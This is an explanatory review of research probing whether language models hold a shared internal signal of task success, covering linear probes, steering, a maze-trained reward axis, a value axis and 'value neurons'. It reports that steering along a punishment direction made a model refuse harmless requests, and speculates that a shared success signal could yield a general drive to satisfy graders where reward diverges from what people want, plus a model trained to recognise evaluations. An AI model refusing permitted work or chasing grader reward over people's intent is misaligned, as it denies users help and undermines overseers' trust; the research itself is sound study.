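# Probing for shared internal representations of task success across environments

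## What a representation of success is

A success representation is a pattern in the internal activity of a trained neural network that varies with how well a task is going, or how well it went. Researchers have looked for such patterns in small networks that run mazes and play video games, and in language models that solve mathematics problems, write code and shop on simulated websites. A single network often does several of these tasks. Researchers do not yet know whether it has one success pattern for all its tasks or a separate pattern for each kind, or what any such pattern tracks.

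### Reward, value and surprise

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation from its environment and picks an action. The environment may be a maze, a web shop or a folder of code. For a language model working on an algebra problem, the environment is little more than the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word) to it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions.

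Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high reward become more likely. Reward is a number assigned by a grader, which can be a game's score counter, unit tests that run the agent's code, a program that compares the final answer with a key, or a second model that judges the work. Graders make mistakes, so reward doesn't always match real success. For example, unit tests pass some broken programs.

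The state, s, is the agent's situation, which for a language model is usually the text so far. The value of a state is the agent's expected reward from there on, written V(s) = E[r | s]. If the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, value is the probability of success. To measure value, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, stop a model at the end of a paragraph, let it finish the problem many times from that point, and average the results. Value depends on the policy as well as the state, so the same half-finished proof has a higher value for a better solver.

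The temporal-difference (TD) error is the change in value from one step to the next, V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}). It is positive when a step goes better than expected and negative when it goes worse. (The full formula multiplies the later value by a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. With a factor of 1 it drops out.)

Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, so the value at the start is 0.5. It finds a good substitution, and now 8 of 10 continuations end correctly. The value is 0.8 and the TD error is +0.3. Then it drops a minus sign, and only 3 of 10 continuations end correctly, so the value falls to 0.3 and the TD error is −0.5. If the final answer is wrong, the reward is 0 and the last error is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The three errors add up to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the starting value. A network could represent either the value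 or the TD error without the other. An agent doing well on an easy task has a high value and a TD error near zero throughout.

Many game-playing agents have a critic, a component trained to output an estimate of value. The agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), which plays a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, has one. Language models normally have no such output, so researchers need experiments to find out whether they estimate value internally.

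### Four things called success

Papers on this subject use the word "success" for at least four quantities, and a method that reads one of them may not work for another.

Expected outcome, also called value, is the chance that a task will end well. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) studies it as the likelihood that a model's current strategy will achieve its goals. It can be high before the agent has done anything.

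Progress so far is the share of its work an agent has completed. For a language model that reasons in text, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, define it as k / (k + m), where k is the number of tokens written and m is the expected number still to come. With 300 written and 700 to come, progress is 0.3. Progress does not measure quality, since a model can be nine tenths of the way through a wrong solution. It is also hard to distinguish from position in the text. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to identify which tenth of its reasoning the model had reached. The best classifier was right 35.9% of the time, against 10% for guessing, but only 21.2% on texts longer than 16,000 tokens. They caution that it may partly rely on token position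 and typical text length.

A goal condition, such as a lamp being on or a file existing, can also become true in the world without the agent noticing. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) describes an agent that turns on a lamp as asked and then keeps walking around the house. The paper's benchmark scores the state of a simulated house separately from the agent's closing report on it. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, brought about the right state in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, respectively. When a correct report was also required, their success rates were 37.1% and 17.4%. These results measure behaviour, not internal activity, but they make it plausible that "the lamp is on" and "the task is finished" would have different internal representations.

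Finally, success can mean that finished work is judged correct, and it matters who judges. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes objective correctness (whether the answer is right by an external standard) from self-judgement (whether the model says it is right when asked). In Lu's example, a model gives 197 as the product of 14 and 14, when the right answer is 196, and then assigns a probability of 0.86 to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. The grader's verdict is a third quantity, which can differ from both.

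### Reading and changing a network's activity

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, and for each token or time step, it computes a list of numbers, the hidden state. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model that appears in many of these experiments, each hidden state has 3,584 numbers. Two are enough to show how the tools work. Imagine a network that attempts four mazes and four coding tasks, succeeds at half of each, and ends with these hidden states:

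| Attempt | Hidden state | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, success | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Maze, success | (6, 5) | 12 | 1 |
| Maze, failure | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Maze, failure | (3, 4) | 6 | −1 |
| Code, success | (5, 1) | 10 | 4 |
| Code, success | (1, 3) | 2 | −2 |
| Code, failure | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Code, failure | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |

A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states along which some quantity, such as success, is thought to vary. We score a hidden state along a direction by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products. For example, the hidden state (6, 5) scores 6 × 1 + 5 × (−1) = 1 along the direction (1, −1).

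The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. The successful mazes average (4, 3) and the failed ones (2, 3), so the difference-of-means direction is (2, 0). It uses the two averages and ignores how the attempts scatter around them. (Sparse autoencoders find directions without any labels, by breaking hidden states into many learned features of which only a few are active at once.)

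A linear probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train on labelled hidden states. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) label each answer y = +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. They then find the weights θ and offset b that minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y(θ·h + b))), where h is the hidden state, plus a penalty on large weights. The score θ·h + b converts into a probability, so a score of 1 means a 73% chance of a right answer and a score of −1 means 27%. Because the probe has to classify every example, its direction depends on how the examples are scattered. In the mazes, both groups spread out along the diagonal, so the best probe direction is (1, −1), perpendicular to the diagonal.

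AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, here successes and failures. It is the fraction of success-failure pairs in which the success scores higher. Along (1, −1), the successful mazes score higher in all four pairs, so the AUROC is 1.0. Along (2, 0), the successes score 4 and 12 and the failures score 2 and 6. The success scores higher in every pair except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 0.75. A random score would give about 0.5. If the pairs mix easy and hard tasks, a probe can get a high AUROC just by detecting which tasks are hard. For this reason, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also gives a within-task AUROC, which compares only attempts at the same task.

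Transfer means applying a direction from one task to another without refitting it. Applying the maze probe (1, −1) to the coding rows gives the successes scores of 4 and −2 and both failures a score of 1. The successes score higher in two of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. The network does distinguish good code from bad, but along a different direction. A new probe trained on the coding rows would find (1, 2), along which the successes both score 7 and the failures score 4 and 1.

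Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles, and −0.32 for (1, −1) and (1, 2). Real cases often fall between 0 and 1. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to hit a target. They looked for one direction that tracks whether the target is still reachable and another that tracks whether the final answer will be right. At any step, the target may be reachable even though the final answer will be wrong. For example, with 50 and 4 left and a target of 200, the player can multiply them to hit the target but may add them instead. In the parts of the network where the two directions agreed best, their cosine similarity was around 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees.

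Steering uses a direction to change the network instead of reading it. While the network runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state and observes how behaviour changes. Adding (2, 0) to the failed maze state (3, 4) gives (5, 4), and the maze probe's score goes from −1 to 1. Even if the probe is good, the agent may still not find its way out. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares directions ranging from probe-like ones to the difference of means in three language models. It sets the steering strength so that every direction disturbs unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than the ones that probed best, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So if steering along a probe's direction does nothing,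 the network may still use the information the probe reads.

### Three views

Some researchers think a language model has one general success signal and uses it everywhere. Jiang and colleagues built a direction in Qwen3-8B from a guessing game about edits to paragraphs, and it also separated confident from unconfident answers to competition mathematics problems and correct code from corrupted code. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, presented at ICML in 2026, makes a related case for a signal of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals, and argues that this signal is present before reinforcement learning begins. If this view is right, a success direction built from mazes should also separate good code from bad, and steering along it should affect the model on both mazes and code.

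On the opposing view, each kind of task has its own direction, as in the table. Azizian and colleagues trained probes for correct answers on seven sets of questions and found that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes transferred mainly between similar sets, such as two collections of general-knowledge questions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower similarities between the correctness directions for science questions, biology questions and questions built around common misconceptions, with no pair above 0.31 across five models.

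A shared signal may also represent something other than success. A model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a probe trained to tell right from wrong may pick up endorsement instead. Lu tested this on right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. In four language models, the direction for the model's judgement of its own answers transferred between mathematics and questions about film actors, but the direction for objective correctness did not. On this view, successful transfer is weak evidence that a probe has found a signal of real success, because the model's opinion of its own work would transfer too.

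These views are more compatible than they sound because they partly concern different senses of success. A network could have a shared signal for expected outcome and separate signals for whether a program runs or a date is right.

Whether a model represents success the same way across tasks matters because training might build on that representation. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of different tasks has been rewarded for success in all of them. If its network has a single signal that rises whenever things go well, training could tie behaviour to that signal. The result might be a general drive to succeed that carries over to tasks the agent was never trained on, including tasks where what the grader rewards is not what people want. If each kind of task has a separate signal, such a drive is less likely because it has no common signal to attach to, though training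 could still produce one by another route. A shared signal would also be useful to auditors, and Jiang and colleagues suggest using it to measure a model's goals without relying on what the model reports about itself. But finding such a signal would not show that it motivates the model. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate a small grid. At 34% to 58% of the decision points, depending on the model, a probe on the hidden states identified the best move while the model chose a worse one.

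## The case for one general signal

One reason to expect a single success signal in a language model is that its training text contains many attempts at tasks, and the signs that an attempt is going badly ("wait", "that can't be right", "I give up") are much the same in algebra homework as on a cooking forum. The model could reuse one estimate of how an attempt is going to help predict the next word in both settings.

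Two studies from 2026 are the best evidence for a general signal. In each, the researchers built a direction in one setting and tested it in unrelated ones. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) started from a maze in *How's it going?* (also presented at ICML as *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*), and Jiang and colleagues started from a guessing game about edits to paragraphs. Both directions affected how confident a model sounds and how often it backtracks on unrelated problems.

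### A maze of neutral emoji

Most training tasks already have associations for the model. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code can become generally hostile, a result known as emergent misalignment, but insecure code already has a bad reputation in the text the model learned from. Han and colleagues wanted to see what reward does when it carries as little meaning as possible.

The researchers built a grid maze in which every tile shows a triangular ruler, card index or receipt emoji. Stepping on a ruler earns a large reward, stepping on a card index brings a penalty, and stepping on a receipt brings a very small penalty. They call these tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but those names never appear in the model's input. Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, a public replication built on the original code, gives the rewards as +20 for Gold, −10 for Mold and −0.1 per step on Path. With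 these values, a 50-step detour around a Mold tile is well worth taking, because it reduces the total reward by 5 instead of 10.

On each turn, the model receives text giving its coordinates, such as (50, 49), and the symbol on each neighbouring tile, and it replies with N, E, S or W. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. Its training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, compares several attempts at the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

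After training, Han and colleagues recorded the model's hidden states and sorted the trajectories by the tile on which they ended. Write a_Gold, a_Mold and a_Path for the three average hidden states. The reward vector and the punishment vector are then

v_Gold = a_Gold − ½(a_Mold + a_Path)

v_Mold = a_Mold − ½(a_Gold + a_Path)

Each vector is again a difference of means, comparing one outcome with the other two. As a control, the researchers also computed the vectors in the model before maze training. In the trained model, v_Gold and v_Mold pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.85. Han and colleagues took this to mean that reward and punishment are two ends of one axis.

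### Whether the vectors are opposite by construction

The formulas make some of this opposition inevitable, because each vector subtracts half of the other's average. Suppose the three averages were unrelated, say (1, 0, 0) for Gold, (0, 1, 0) for Mold and (0, 0, 1) for Path. Then v_Gold is (1, −½, −½), v_Mold is (−½, 1, −½), and their cosine similarity is −0.5. Without the Path trajectories it would be exactly −1, whatever the network had learned. So −0.85 should probably be compared with −0.5 rather than 0, which makes it less impressive than it looks.

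Han has replied that the researchers included the Path trajectories so that the opposition would not be trivial. In an appendix, they subtract only the Path average, so that v_Gold = a_Gold − a_Path, and the two vectors still point in opposite directions. This is a much better test, because the formula now tends to make the vectors point in similar directions. In the toy example, subtracting only Path gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine similarity is +0.5. Han adds that the Path average lies between the other two but off the line joining them. One axis therefore captures much of the difference between the outcomes, though not all of it.

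Africa's replication also suggests that the opposition comes from learning. In a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity was +0.15 after 100 training steps and −0.86 after 375, calculated with the same formula. In Llama-3.1-8B, which never mastered the maze, it stayed at +0.09. Africa concludes that the axis appears in models that master the task, which fits the numbers but rests on very few models. The result for Qwen3-4B, the model closest to the original experiment, was only −0.54, about what three unrelated averages would give. All these figures come from late layers. In early layers, the cosine was strongly negative for every model because Gold and Mold are different emoji.

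### Tests outside the maze

Han and colleagues looked at what the opposite vectors do in other settings, because the vectors would be of little interest if they represented only "ruler" and "card index".

One check, the logit lens, multiplies a direction by the matrix that turns the last hidden state into word probabilities, which shows the words that the direction makes more likely. The punishment vector made words for failure and impossibility more likely.

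A second check compared v_Gold and v_Mold with vectors for emotions. Researchers at Anthropic had previously built a vector for each of 171 emotions by recording a model's activity while it read short stories about characters who felt them. The main line of variation among these vectors ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of such studies, reports that v_Gold fell on the pleasant side of this line and v_Mold on the unpleasant side, and that the vectors from the untrained model did not divide this way. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity of +0.12. Two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.12 is unlikely to be chance, but the two lines are still close to perpendicular.

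The steering experiments are the main evidence. Han and colleagues steered the model with the vectors while it did tasks that had no connection with the maze, and they measured four things:

- Sentiment: with the punishment vector the model wrote more negatively, including about itself.
- Confidence: it reported less confidence in its answers.
- Backtracking: it abandoned and restarted its reasoning more often, to a degree the researchers call pathological.
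- Refusal: it turned down more requests, including harmless ones.

The reward vector had the opposite effect on all four. A direction that only encoded something about mazes probably wouldn't change whether a model answers a harmless question, so the results favour a general signal of some kind.

But these effects come from intervening on the network. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) surveyed the evidence on states of this kind and found that ordinary inputs produce weaker and less consistent states than steering does. They list the maze axis's effects on confidence, backtracking and refusals as shown only by steering. A model that has just failed at something might shift along the axis, but too little to change what it does.

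The axis also carries information without steering. In the maze-trained model, hidden states scored higher along v_Gold when the model reached Gold and when it correctly answered questions in mathematics and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering subjects the maze did not teach, such as law and biology. They scored higher along v_Mold when it answered incorrectly.

Models are usually more confident when they are right, so an axis that only measured confidence would pass this test too. Han and colleagues sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared right and wrong answers within each bin. The right answers still scored higher on the axis, so it carries information that the bins miss. It is less clear how much of that information goes beyond confidence, because a single bin may contain answers with quite different confidence, and an axis that only measured confidence could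 still separate them.

### Controls and the untrained model

The card index emoji might already have had unpleasant associations, which could explain the effects. To check, Han and colleagues changed which emoji earned the reward and which earned the penalty, and they got the same effects. The results also held across model sizes, model families and training algorithms, and in models with and without instruction tuning (the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They held whether training adjusted all the weights or only a small add-on to them.

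Another control replaced the reward with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example outputs without scoring success or failure. The effects largely persisted. The model seems to need only to learn from the maze that it should seek one tile and avoid another, and a numerical reward is one of several ways to teach that. The result also makes it less likely that the axis is produced by reinforcement learning specifically.

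Han and colleagues also added the trained model's vectors to the original model, which had never seen the maze. Their most surprising finding is that the effects on sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal all appeared there too. The axis also separated right from wrong answers to the mathematics and MMLU questions. It did not separate Gold from Mold, which is expected because the original model had not learned what the emoji meant in the maze.

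The direction therefore existed before training, and training linked the maze to it. Before training, the difference in activations between heading for a ruler and heading for a card index pointed in an uninformative direction. After training, it pointed along an axis that the model already used for something else. Han and colleagues say that reinforcement learning "recruits" this axis. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a follow-up study that supports this. It examined the part of activation space that a model can put into words and found that the axis overlapped with it slightly but reliably before training, and that training increased the overlap.

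Han and colleagues found the effects even in models that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. This supports the idea of a general signal, since it suggests that the signal comes from the text and would appear in any model trained on similar text. But it makes the researchers' interpretation of the axis, as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, harder to accept as it stands, because a model that only predicts text has no obvious goals of its own. It does have to track how things are going for the student or the detective whose words it is continuing. The Anthropic study of emotions, as Williams describes it, found that the model used the same vectors for its own side of a conversation, for the user and for characters in stories. If the maze axis works the same way, it is a general signal of success for whoever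 the text is about, whether that is the model or someone else.

Han acknowledges that the paper doesn't show whether the axis follows the total reward of a whole walk through the maze or just the final tile, and that evidence from outside the maze is not very broad. Han's team also asked the trained models about the emoji directly, but the answers were unclear and the team left them out of the paper. Han guesses that the models do not "like" the ruler outside the maze.

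### The value axis

To build the direction, Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read conversations in which someone gradually works out how to earn approval, without training the model further.

Each conversation is a game in which the player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or naming a gemstone. The player has up to five attempts per paragraph, and the only feedback is +1 or −1. The criterion stays the same throughout. At a random point between the second and sixth paragraphs, the player finds the criterion and gets every later paragraph right on the first try.

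There are 300 such conversations, covering 50 criteria. Real play would have been messy, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns following a script. A program or a second call to Claude then checked whether each rewritten paragraph met the criterion.

The direction comes from the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose the criterion is a dash, and the player turns "I just ate a sandwich" into "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The researchers average the hidden states over the words after the dash and subtract the average over the words before it. In symbols,

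v = (1/|C|) Σ_c ( mean of h_t for t after the criterion is met − mean of h_t for t before )

where C is the set of conversations and h_t is the hidden state at token t. The score of any other text is the average cosine similarity between v and the hidden states of its tokens.

On 25 criteria that were not used to build the direction, the score from layers 21 and 22 separated words before the key token, a dash, from words after it with an AUROC above 0.95. However, the words after the dash always come later in the paragraph, both in the conversations used to build the direction and in those used to test it. A direction that partly measured position would therefore also do well.

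It is also debatable whether value rises at that point. The player states the criterion in its reasoning before it writes the dash, so a reader with a good estimate of future reward should already expect the +1. The dash mainly marks that the condition has now been met. In the terms of the previous section, the contrast may reflect a satisfied goal condition at least as much as an expected outcome.

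### Mathematics and code

The experiments on other tasks therefore matter more. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and asked it after each attempt whether its answer was correct. The hidden states scored higher on the axis when the model replied "yes" than when it replied "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis isn't just responding to the word "yes". The average score over the ten tokens before the reply also distinguished questions on which the model was mostly confident from those on which it was mostly not, with an AUROC above 0.75.

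The researchers also looked at attempts in which the model changed its mind. They generated ten attempts at each AIME problem, 4,550 in total, and 1,584 of them contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake". These attempts had lower scores on average than the others, even when the researchers compared stretches at the same distance from the start, and the score dropped sharply just before the model reversed course. One would expect a signal of value to fall in this way when an attempt runs into trouble.

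However, this evidence compares the axis with the model's statements about its own work and with its behaviour, not with the correct answers to the problems, so a signal of self-judgement would produce the same results.

The coding test does use an external standard. Jiang and colleagues took 225 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, each with a correct Python solution and a version with a bug. They also made three other damaged versions of each solution: one with a syntax error, one with its lines shuffled, and one with every variable name replaced by a single letter. They presented the code to the model as its own reply. The correct version scored higher on average in every comparison.

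The axis reacted more strongly to working code with ugly names than to broken code that looked normal. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 1.05 for shuffled lines and 0.69 for single-letter names, but smaller for real bugs and syntax errors. Jiang and colleagues reasonably point out that bugs and syntax errors are hard to detect because they leave the code looking much like the original. But renaming variables consistently doesn't change what a program does, so a pure signal of success should score the renamed code as high as the original. At least part of the axis probably measures how much the code resembles good code.

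### Steering the value axis

To test whether the model uses the direction, the researchers steered along it at layer 21, both while the model read its prompt and while it wrote. In their checks across layers, they steered by up to half the length of a typical hidden state, which is a large change.

Pushing toward high value made the model more likely to predict that a half-finished AIME attempt would end correctly and, when the researchers inverted the question, less likely to predict that it would end incorrectly. It also reduced the share of attempts with any backtracking. Pushing toward low value had the opposite effects. In the coding problems, pushing toward high value produced shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints (notes that state what kind of data a variable holds), while pushing toward low value produced long solutions with rambling comments.

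The measures are stated confidence, backtracking and length, and a more confident model isn't necessarily a better one. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen has to write a program that decides whether one string can become another by repeatedly sorting parts of it. Without steering, it writes a short program with type hints. Steering toward high value only removes the hints, while steering toward low value produces a different program after a long explanation. Steering changed how confident the answers looked, but all three programs are wrong. Each returns false for "21" and "12", although sorting "21" gives "12".

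### Training a preference

If the value axis is general, training a model to prefer something new should raise that thing's score on the axis, even if the training doesn't use the axis. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to each pick one word, such as "accordion", from short lists. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They trained another ten copies to avoid a word. The table shows how the copies behaved and how often the trained word scored highest or lowest in its list on the value axis. Each list had four or five words, so chance is 20 to 25%.

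| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the preferred word (50 models) | 27% | 88% |
| Preferred word scores highest when the model says it (50 models) | 21% | 36.2% |
| Preferred word scores highest when it appears in the user's message (10 models) | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Avoided word scores lowest when the model says it (10 models) | 21.9% | 27.3% |

The rise from 21% to 36.2% is real, and 44 of the 50 models moved in that direction, but it is much smaller than the change in behaviour. The trained models chose their word nearly nine times in ten, yet in almost two thirds of the trials some other word scored higher on the axis. So the axis doesn't capture most of what the models learned about which word to pick.

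The change spread beyond the lists. In ordinary sentences containing the preferred word, its score rose about 25 times as much as the scores of the other 49 words. The researchers also asked 20 of the models to use their word when naming functions and variables in coding problems. The programs were shorter and had fewer comments and type hints, as they had under steering toward high value. Control words made no difference. In 11 models trained to avoid a word, using that word had the opposite effect. Training a model to prefer an arbitrary word such as "keyboard" therefore made it write code as though it were more confident in the solution. This is the paper's most striking evidence for a shared signal, because the word-list task and coding have almost nothing in common.

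Other results suggest that a shared direction can measure a different quantity for each subject, so that training in one subject changes only that subject's scores. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose for correct answers to new GSM8K problems but not for correct answers to problems from MATH, a harder set. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions also raised scores only for questions of the same kind.

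### Confidence, approval or value

Jiang and colleagues mostly describe the axis as tracking confidence, and much of the evidence supports that description. Among 57,432 real user prompts scored on the axis, those asking the model to extract facts from a supplied text made up 33% of the highest-scoring quarter and none of the lowest. Politically sensitive questions ("is Taiwan China?") and open-ended requests, such as one for a paragraph about a Scottish town, were more common among the low scores. A model is probably more confident on a clearly specified task, and its chance of doing well is also higher, so these prompts don't separate confidence from value. The pattern was absent in the pretrained version of Qwen3-8B, so later training must have produced it. It may have done so by rewarding particular kinds of answer, in which case the axis would partly measure expected approval.

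One experiment bears directly on approval. From the same conversations, the researchers built a second direction, the boundary axis, by comparing the paragraph after the discovery with the one in which it happened. The player receives its first +1 between the two. After preference training, the preferred word scored higher on the boundary axis even when it appeared in the user's message, where its score on the value axis hardly changed. Steering the word in the user's message up the boundary axis made an untrained model choose it 44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%, while steering it up the value axis did not make the model choose it more often. The researchers interpret the boundary axis as a general sense of how good something is, or how likely it is to please the user, and the value axis as the model's confidence in what it is doing.

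This clarifies what the value axis is but weakens the case for one signal. The two directions come from the same model and games, and both look general, but they have different functions. If value strictly means expected reward, the boundary axis arguably fits that definition at least as well as the value axis does, since the first +1 is when the player can start to expect further rewards. So the success signal in Qwen3-8B may be at least two signals, one for how good a thing is and one for how well the model's own attempt is going.

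### Comparing the two directions

Jiang and colleagues cite the maze study, call its axis related to theirs and say that its findings align with their own. The steering effects do align. In both studies, steering one way along the direction raises confidence and reduces backtracking, and steering the other way does the opposite. But neither paper reports how similar the two directions are, and nobody else appears to have measured it. Measuring it would take a new experiment that builds both directions in one model, because the main results come from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whose hidden states have different numbers of dimensions.

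Similar effects do not guarantee similar directions. Many changes to a network could make it hesitate, and two separate signals might both feed into whatever controls hesitation. The tests also overlap only partly, since Jiang and colleagues did not measure sentiment or refusals, and Han and colleagues did not train preferences for words. A maze vector built from rewarded and punished moves might also match the boundary axis better than the value axis. The most informative test would measure the angle between the two directions, then remove one from the hidden states and check whether the other still separates right answers from wrong ones and still changes confidence.

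The evidence also covers few models. Africa's replication used models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Jiang and colleagues repeated their construction in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, where it again worked on new criteria. They used that axis in only one case study, on a version of the model trained to recognise when it is being evaluated. This version scored higher on the axis for prompts it treated as evaluations (Cohen's d of about 0.7), but the researchers could not say whether this was because the model associated evaluations with reward or because evaluations have clearer criteria for success. Neither study built its direction from a long task with tools, such as fixing a bug across many files, where an agent may work for an hour without feedback on whether its approach is right.

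## Neurons and sparse features for errors and progress

If a language model has one general success signal, it could be confined to a small, fixed part of the network. Researchers could then measure the signal in any task with little compute and switch it off to see how the model behaves without it. Xu and colleagues searched the individual dimensions of the hidden state for such a part. Other groups have searched the learned features of sparse autoencoders, mostly for features that respond to errors.

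### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues call each number in a hidden state a neuron, so every layer of Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 neurons. They trained a value probe, a small two-layer network, to estimate the value at every token of an answer from one layer's hidden state. The training method, TD learning, moves each estimate toward the next one and the last estimate toward the reward. For example, if the estimates during a three-token answer are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 and the answer is right, the reward is 1 and the TD errors are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of the squared errors, here 0.41.

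They then tested how well the probe, applied at the end of the question before the model had written any of its answer, separated questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. To find out which neurons mattered, they added up the sizes of the weights leading from each neuron into the probe, deleted the neurons with the smallest totals and tested again. The AUROC hardly changed even after they had deleted 99% of the neurons, which in Qwen 2.5 7B leaves about 36. Xu and colleagues call the remaining neurons value neurons. The AUROC was similarly stable for school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500), science questions (ARC), coding and instruction following, and in models from the Llama and Phi families.

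This shows that a few dozen neurons are enough for the probe, though the other 99% may carry the same information. The signal is also modest. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length was the better predictor on both sets. The probe did better at the end of the finished answer, where its AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

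The neurons that survive for one task tend to survive for others. Xu and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of neurons as the number they share divided by the number that appear in either. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the overlap between GSM8K, MATH500 and ARC was above chance for every pair, and it rose sharply as the sets shrank to the most important neurons. The top 1% of neurons in the original Qwen 2.5 7B and in a version trained further with reinforcement learning had an overlap of 0.283, against 0.005 by chance, or about 16 of the 36 neurons in each set. Much of the set was therefore in place before reinforcement learning, as was the maze axis.

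### Switching the neurons off

A probe can read neurons that the model ignores, so Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero and let the model answer questions. On MATH500, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.0% when they did this in layer 2, to 13.6% in layer 3, to 29.4% in layer 4 and to 1.2% in layer 5. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6% on average. They also tried five sets of questions with the layer 2 neurons:

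| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

The researchers suggest that the neurons may be necessary for reasoning and specifically related to reward. I would expect a model that had only lost its estimate of success to behave differently.

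Such a model should still be able to do algebra, though it might give up too early or fail to notice a mistake. A fall to 1.2% looks more like general damage to the network. A model can also succeed or fail at factual questions, so a general value signal ought to matter for them too. The difference between the two kinds of question may come from answer length. A solution to a competition problem can run to hundreds of tokens, each depending on earlier ones, so the effects of slight damage accumulate, while naming a city takes a word or two.

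Xu and colleagues raise another problem themselves. In most language models, a few neurons have much larger activations than the rest, and later layers can depend on them for reasons unrelated to reward. If the probe's selection method favours these neurons, zeroing them would break the model, and the same neurons would be selected across tasks, which would explain the overlap.

Two controls count against this explanation. Zeroing neurons that earlier research had found to have unusually large activations did much less harm, leaving accuracy on MATH500 at 76.0% for one such set and 65.8% for another. When the researchers trained a similar probe to predict the next token instead of the reward, its top neurons overlapped with the value neurons by only 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance, so the selection method doesn't pick the same neurons whatever the probe's target. The researchers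 call their evidence preliminary and do not settle what role large activations play or whether a probe trained on different answers would select the same neurons.

### Dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons in animal brains respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Xu and colleagues looked for an equivalent by fitting a second probe to TD errors, measured as the change in value from one paragraph to the next. They kept only the paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3. Pruning again left a small set of neurons that predicted these changes about as well as the full set.

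The predictions were not very accurate. Their rank correlation with the measured TD errors, averaged over all layers, was 0.281, where 1 would be perfect, and it fell to 0.152 when the researchers included changes as small as 0.1. The paper's pictures are more impressive, with neuron 1517 in layer 5 peaking when the model finds a key step and dipping when it makes a mistake, but they show only a handful of chosen solutions.

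The better evidence is that using the probe to guide a model's reasoning raised its accuracy. The researchers had a model write four candidates for each next paragraph and keep the one that the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three models, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a candidate at random and 67.3% for picking the one that the model itself rated most likely to be correct. The probe therefore seems to carry some information about progress that the model's own ratings lack. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% to 94.4%, though both are sets of mathematics problems.

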